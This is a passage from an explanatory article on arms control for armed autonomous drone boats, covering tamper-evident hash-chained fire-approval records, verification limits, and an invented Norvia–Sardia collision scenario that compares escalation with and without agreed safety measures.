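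Intrusive inspections could also show a rival how to fool an autonomous boat. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem of verifying military AI with the treaty that bans biological weapons, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

#### Records that investigators open later

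Investigators could instead check human control after an incident. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed records for this purpose in 2013. A version for drone boats could work like this:

1. Whenever the boat asks to fire, a sealed recorder stores the sensor picture, the time and the officer's answer.
2. The recorder turns the entry into a short code, or hash. Changing anything in the entry would give a different hash.
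3. Each new hash also depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing every later hash.
4. The navy regularly sends the latest hash to a neutral body. The hash reveals nothing about the entries.
5. After an incident, the navy opens only the relevant entries, and investigators check them against the hashes.

The navy would have to send the hashes about once a minute. If it sent them once a day, it would have hours to invent an approval or a malfunction before anyone could notice.

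The harder such a record is to fake, the more it could calm a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack was an accident, and that a navy whose boat had malfunctioned could produce a valid record 90% of the time. If a navy that had attacked on purpose could fake one only 5% of the time, a record that looked valid would raise the government's estimate to 82%. If it could fake one 50% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 31%.

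A record can show that an officer pressed a button, and how quickly, but not whether the officer understood the situation. It also does not cover a boat that sailed without a recorder or sank before sending its last entries. Investigators open the record days or weeks later, so it cannot help anyone who must decide within minutes whether to fire back.

#### What AI researchers could add

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control specialists cannot solve these problems without AI researchers. They want the two groups to work out which model weights, code, training data and logs countries could open to inspection without revealing secrets. They also call for tamper-resistant safeguards and research into whether limits on computing power could make military AI less dangerous.

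Limits on computing power might work for the largest models, which need big data centres. They would do little about drone boats, because a small onboard computer can recognise a target and steer towards it. Research on inspections and logs looks more useful for these boats, though none of it is ready to use. Meanwhile, governments can start with rules about behaviour that other navies can see.

### An invented collision between drone boats

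In this invented example, the states of Norvia and Sardia each patrol a disputed reef with three armed drone boats. At 2 am, one boat from each side swerves to avoid a fishing vessel, and the two drone boats collide. The impact breaks the Norvian boat's antenna.

Without any of the measures, the night could go like this:

- 2:00: The Norvian boat's software mistakes the impact and the lost link for an attack. It fires, and the Sardian boat starts to burn.
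- 2:01: The other Sardian boats return fire. The other Norvian boats detect these shots and join in.
- 2:04: Officers ashore see the fighting. The Norvian officer has no data from the first boat and believes that Sardia fired first.
- 2:10: Sardia sends a nearby frigate to protect its boats.
- 2:25: A Norvian boat classifies the frigate as hostile and launches a missile. Twelve sailors die.
- 2:40: Sardia's president hears about an unprovoked attack. Norvia's president hears that Sardia started it.

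Now suppose that both navies have adopted the measures, but that a software fault lets the same Norvian boat fire without approval:

- The day before: Each navy tells the other that three uncrewed boats will be at the reef.
- 2:00: The Norvian boat fires, and the Sardian boat starts to burn. All the other boats hold fire, back away and ask for instructions.
- 2:01: The Norvian boat, which has lost its link, switches on the agreed lights for a vehicle out of control.
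- 2:03: The Sardian duty officer knows from the notice and the markings that nobody was aboard, and refuses permission to fire.
- 2:06: The Norvian duty officer calls on the navies' hotline, reports losing contact with a boat and asks Sardia to stay clear of it.
- 2:15: The boat's weapons shut down automatically after 15 minutes without contact.
- 2:40: Both presidents hear that a machine has destroyed another machine. The frigate has stayed where it was.
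- The following weeks: Norvia opens the boat's records, and the two navies meet to change their rules for avoiding collisions.

Sardia's pause made the biggest difference, and it did not depend on trusting Norvia. If Sardia had adopted it and Norvia had not, Sardia might have lost all three boats before an officer decided what to do, but it would not have lost any sailors. This supports the conclusion, from the wargame Breaking Defense described, that the United States should adopt safety rules for its drones even if China refuses.

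The markings would not have helped if the Norvian boat had fired at a crewed ship, because Sardia would then have had deaths to respond to. The hotline would have been useless if the officer in Norvia had needed a minister's permission to call. Sardia might believe Norvia's explanation once, but probably not if another Norvian boat malfunctioned at the same reef a month later.
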